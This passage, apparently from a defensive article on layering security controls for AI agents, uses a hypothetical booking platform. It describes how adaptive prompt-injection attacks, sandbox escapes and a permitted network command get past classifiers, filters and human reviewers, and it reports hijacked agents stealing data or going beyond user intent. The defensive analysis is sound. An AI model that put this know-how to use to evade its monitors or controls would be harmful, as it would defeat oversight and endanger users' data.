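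*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split when it tested the chatbots Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including nearly all that relied on fixed disguises. Most of the successful attacks were ones that adapted.

A 320-try test is reasonable for the booking platform, even though the developer could block a customer after a few suspicious emails. OpenClaw is open source, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and send only an email that works. A limit on attempts is most useful when the attacker can't practise elsewhere.

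### Hard limits and filters

Van hamme and colleagues conclude from the booking platform that the best controls, such as sandboxes, permitted lists and read-only database accounts, limit what an agent can do. They advise against relying mainly on filters on what the agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it, much as an operating system does with any program.

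Schneider adds that a control that only slows attackers down is less useful when attacks are easy to automate. A 15% miss rate may seem acceptable when each attempt takes a person hours, but not when a model can try thousands of variations overnight. He cites a similar warning from Anthropic about attackers who use models.

The tests by Ma and colleagues support this advice. Three of the defences that restrict actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, including the open ones on which the filters did badly. A rule that a summary task can't send money holds however the attacker words the instructions. DRIFT relies only partly on fixed rules. It also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and adaptive attacks more than doubled its failures on the three main models.

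The evidence is still thin, and several of the researchers who ran the tests helped invent ROPE. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers have mostly tested action limits on fixed benchmarks, as they once tested filters, and argues that current confidence in the limits is premature.

Hard limits also fail in practice, often because someone has misconfigured them. The Claude models in the incidents Anthropic reported should have been behind a hard limit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the part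 that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part was already past the checks. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of these faults, but they found that running the agents safely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

A limit can also work exactly as configured and still allow an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. It allowed one network-testing command without approval, and an attacker could use that command to leak passwords and keys. The booking platform has the same weakness if its recipient list allows replies to the attacker. The paper treats checking whether a policy matches what people intended as an unsolved problem.

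Hard limits can also make an agent less useful. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL, the most effective of the ten defences overall, reduced task completion the most on four of the five models, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Filters can have the same problem. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

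On balance, the case for hard limits is good, mainly because their faults are easier to find and fix. A tester can list the routes out of a sandbox and try each one, which isn't possible with all the ways to word an email. A route that the developer closes also stays closed until someone changes the configuration. To test the booking platform's record limit, the developer could open a support session as an invented customer and try to read another customer's bookings with every tool and password the agent can reach. If any attempt succeeds, the limit isn't yet a control, even if the tree shows it as one.

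## What a second control costs and where to place it

Even a control that passes its tests has a price. It takes money and time to run, and it will sometimes block legitimate work.

### False alarms add up

If either of two controls can block an action, both attacks and legitimate actions have to get past both controls. If the controls make mistakes independently, the chance that both miss an attack is the product of their miss rates, but their false alarm rates nearly add up. For example, if each control wrongly blocks 5% of good actions, a good action gets past both 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the pair blocks 9.75% of good actions.

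False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve many actions. In a task with 20 checked actions, one such control raises at least one false alarm 64% of the time, and two do so 87% of the time. Attacks are also rare. If one action in 10,000 is an attack, the pair raises about 975 false alarms for every attack.

If two controls wrongly block the same 5% of good actions, using both still blocks only 5%. However, a second control adds little protection if it misses the same attacks as the first.

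A team can reduce false alarms by blocking an action only when both controls flag it. Two independent controls that each wrongly block 5% of safe actions would together block 0.25%, but if each misses 10% of attacks, the pair would miss 19%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design of this kind. Auto mode replaces most of the coding agent's requests for permission with a classifier, a language model that judges each risky action. A fast stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage rechecks only those actions.

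| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions missed that went beyond what the user wanted (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft attempts missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Under the two-control rule, the two stages count as one control, because an attack needs to get past only one of them.

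How much a false alarm disrupts the work also depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person. Letting the agent continue after a block keeps the disruption small, but it also lets a hijacked agent try again. If each attempt at data theft independently had a 5.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 16%.

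### Time, money and more software

Nagaraja and Bahsi grade the cost of controls from 1 to 4 instead of estimating it in money. The grade reflects engineering effort, new infrastructure, daily operation and disruption to users. Tighter permissions usually get a 1 or 2. Certificates that let all services verify each other's identity get a 3, because someone has to issue, renew and monitor them. Human approval of high-impact actions gets a 4, because it needs staff for as long as the system runs.

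An LLM judge adds a model call and a short wait to every action it checks. Fixed rules take less compute to run but need maintenance. Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new configuration for each capability a developer adds to the agent.

A control can also give attackers something new to attack. The booking platform could, as a backup control, use a mail server that rejects messages containing another customer's details. The server would need access to the customer list, or a copy of it, to recognise those details, so an attacker who broke into the server could steal the data it was meant to protect.

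### How carefully people approve

Human approval is a common choice for a second control, and a person can notice things that the rules don't cover. But people who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly.

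Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

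The published counts also show that these reviewers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the reviewers had refused only six of those. The other 110 got past both, so adding the reviewers would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make dangerous commands look ordinary. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve a long stream of routine commands, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who sees one request a week.

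Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

Users can also switch approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A team that marks "human approval" on its attack tree should check that users can't disable it.

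### What makes an approval informative

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. So a team should ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that would be harmful or hard to undo.

A fixed rule should decide which actions need approval, because a reviewer who sees only what a filter flags can't catch what it misses. The booking platform could instead require approval for every refund over $200 and every message that contains more than one customer's details.

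The reviewer also needs to see more than the proposed action. Schneider recommends showing the full chain of reasoning behind a sensitive action, but the agent writes that reasoning, and a hijacked agent can write a persuasive explanation. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads. It is safer to show the reviewer facts that the surrounding software has recorded, such as "This message goes to customer A, contains the records of 214 other customers, and follows an email from customer A."

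Schneider also suggests increasing scrutiny automatically when reviewers approve more than 95% of requests. Claude Code's users would exceed that threshold, but so would careful reviewers if 99% of the requests were safe. Putting test attacks in the review queue would measure reviewers' attention better than their approval rate does.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice fits the evidence if such changes are rare enough for a person to read each one.

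### Can redundancy make a system less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can backfire. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

He argues in part that added safeguards can share causes of failure and introduce new ones. Each additional guard might be an insider who helps the thieves. If each guard had a 1% chance of being one, a team of ten would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. Added equipment can also cause failures. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Controls on agents likewise add software, passwords and administrators, which can be new sources of failure.

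Sagan also argued that people put in less effort when they believe someone else is checking. A reviewer may assume the classifier has caught anything serious, while the engineer who maintains the classifier relies on the reviewer. Both controls then work less well than they did when tested separately.

His remaining concern was that people take more risks once they feel protected. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. In its written case for launching, the manufacturer noted that a second seal would hold if the first one failed. Similarly, a team might add a classifier and then let an agent run all night with nobody watching. Anthropic presents longer unattended runs as a benefit of auto mode and reports that business users of the mode submit about 25% more code changes.

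Defenders of redundancy have good replies. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. Sagan himself claims only that redundancy can backfire. A recipient list works the same way whether or not a person checks messages after it, so the concern about reduced effort applies mainly to controls that depend on people.

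If a team gives an agent more work because it has a second control, the agent may face more attacks, which can cancel the control's benefit. If the second control cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%, it would take ten times as many attacks to do so. If the two controls' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7%, and 2.7 times as many attacks would be enough. For Yang's pair of LLM judges, which cut misses from 10.5% to 5.2%, the figure is about twice as many. A weak second control is therefore dangerous if the team treats it as a reason to double the agent's workload. The extra work has value, so a team may reasonably accept some added risk for it, but it should decide this before installing the control.

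### What a defence budget buys

Nagaraja and Bahsi offer one way to compare sets of controls before building them. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, they divide each attack on a healthcare assistant into two stages. The attacker first gains access, then carries out the attack. Each step has a CVSS exploitability score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

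Each control changes one or more of these factors. Multi-factor login raises the privileges an attacker needs, and human approval makes the attack depend on another person's action. A control that raises the attack's complexity from Low to High lowers that factor's value from 0.77 to 0.44, so a score of 3.89 falls to 2.22. Logging and alerts change none of the factors, because they don't make an attack harder to carry out.

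For prompt injection, the attacker can gain access in five ways: a stolen login, an infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key or an intercepted connection. As in MATRA, the access stage gets the likelihood score of its easiest route, and the path gets the score of its harder stage. The impact stays the same throughout.

| Controls added | Access | Injection | Path | CVSS score | Cost levels |
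|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protection for users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protection for all five access routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All five access routes, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The best place to spend money on controls depends on the attack path. Protecting one access route helps only a little, because the attacker can use another. Protecting all five routes gives the lowest score, and adding human approval doesn't lower it further. For attacks on the component that assigns tasks, controls on the second stage alone bring the score down to 1.62, and no other combination brings it lower.

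The cost column gives the range of the individual controls' cost levels, not their total, so protecting all five routes appears slightly cheaper than protecting users' computers, even though it includes that protection and five other controls.

The guardrails would also cost less than the table suggests. Each of their three controls raises complexity to High on its own, so one would be enough to give the same score. The cheapest, separate input fields for instructions and data, has a cost level of 1. Nagaraja and Bahsi see it as an advantage that their method helps teams avoid "double-paying" for controls that no longer lower the score. A team that follows the two-control rule pays for exactly such controls, so it has to use the same model for something other than finding controls that lower the score.

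If the protection on all five access routes fails, the path score returns to 3.89. With human approval in place, the score is 2.84 instead. Human approval therefore does add a backup, though the scores in the main table don't reflect this.

Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed how each control would change the factors and did not test the controls against attackers, so these scores are not success rates. The assumption about guardrails is the most doubtful, since adaptive attackers have often got past defences that mark or rewrite untrusted text. In the model, injection also becomes harder whenever most access routes become harder, but a malicious user who already has access can word a prompt as freely as before.

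The value of spending on the access stage depends on the attacker. On the booking platform, that money would do nothing against a customer who emails support, because the customer already has access and the developer can't remove it without closing the support address.

### One node, a shared node or no node

The next table compares several ways to improve the booking platform, starting from one control on each of its three exits. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculations, including an independent 10% miss rate for every control.

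| Change | Attacks that get through | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | Nothing |
| Second control on the email exit | 20% | Some legitimate replies |
| No shell commands in support sessions, with a separate tool for database queries | 19% | Command-line work during support |
| Record limit on the database | 2.7% | Searches across customers |
| No database access in support sessions | 0% | Answers to questions about bookings |

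Adding a second control to one exit helps little if the other exits are unchanged. Removing an exit completely helps only slightly more. The record limit again helps far more, because all the paths share that step.

Removing database access removes the node from these sessions, raises no false alarms and needs no backup control. But the node remains if the agent is only told not to use the database, or if it can still read a database password in a file.

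A developer can restrict a feature instead of removing it. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security and grade agents on seven dimensions of flexibility. For example, an agent's memory can be absent, last for one session or persist across sessions. Its tools can be absent, limited to a known set or open to any addition. To restrict a feature, the developer could move the agent down one level.

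In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta", a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data if an attacker plants the right instructions. Schneider recommends checking every type of session for this combination and removing one of the three where it appears.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

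- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

Despite its name, the rule doesn't require two controls. Its third property includes any change the agent can make, so it covers harmful refunds and deletions as well as leaks. If a task needs all three properties, Meta calls for supervision, such as human approval, but this adds little protection if reviewers approve almost everything.

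Stealing customer records involves all three properties, so both rules would flag it. The record limit largely removes one of those properties, access to private data.

Both rules would miss the booking platform's other two scenarios in some sessions. An agent that could read web pages and query the database, but not change or send anything, would pass both rules, yet a competitor's web page could still make it cause the outage. The wrong update can happen without untrusted input. Willison also objected to treating any two of Meta's properties as safe, because untrusted input combined with the power to make changes can do harm without private data.

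With a limited budget, the developer should first remove capabilities that support sessions don't need, then put a fixed limit on the database step. The developer should next add a different kind of control to the remaining exits, starting with email. Human approval is worthwhile only for rare actions that the developer can't undo.

### Keeping the backup

A backup control can look unnecessary because the system works the same without it. Schneider warns that a team may remove one when it simplifies its controls to match a certification standard. He gives no example of this happening, but the risk is plausible because auditors don't ask for every control that an attack tree shows is needed.

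The standard he discusses, AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has about fifty requirements. Certificates last a year, with new tests each quarter. Core controls apply by default, while supplemental ones count only if the organisation includes them in the audit.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), which contains the table linking the standard to OWASP's top ten risks, also identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements. Schneider points out that a link means only that a requirement is relevant to a risk, so meeting the requirement may not be enough to address it. He compared the eight gaps with the standard's July 2026 release and found that it had partly closed several of them.

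| Gap | Core in July 2026 | Supplemental | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Agents verify each other's identity | Signed messages | Protection against replayed messages |
| Agent identity and containment | – | A verifiable identity for each agent | Kill switches |
| Supply chain | – | Signed code, detection of changed tool definitions | Version control for prompts |
| Spreading failures | Limits on tool calls | – | Separation of planning from execution |
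| Tool management | List of approved tool servers, log of each call | Records of delegated work | Checks that tools do only what they advertise |
| Monitoring of running agents | Monitoring of actions | Sandboxing | – |
| Excessive use and cost | Quotas for each tool | – | Alerts for unusual spending |
| Input and output formats | Validation of output | Validation of data to and from tools | Fixed formats between agent and model |

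Sandboxing is a supplemental control, so a team that kept only the core controls could remove the booking platform's sandbox and still meet the default list. The customer could then break out to a shell again.

The standard changes every quarter and can drop requirements, so a team should check the current release before relying on this table. For example, OWASP's mapping still refers to a requirement on approving system changes that the standard's index already marks as retired. A control recorded only as meeting that requirement would now seem to have no purpose.

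Pressure to follow the AIUC-1 standard may grow. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute AICPA has joined the company behind the standard to offer a certification for AI systems and agents.

Schneider's remedy is to treat the attack tree as the main record and to note next to each unsupported control which node it protects. For a backup, the team should also note which controls it backs up and what would happen if it were removed. The record limit's note might read: "Stops a support session from reading other customers' records. Backs up the sandbox, recipient list and link filter. Without it, the estimated share of successful thefts rises from 2.7% to 27%. Remove only if support sessions lose database access." The note includes a condition for removal because backups cost money and cause false alarms, so the team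 needs to know when it can safely delete one.
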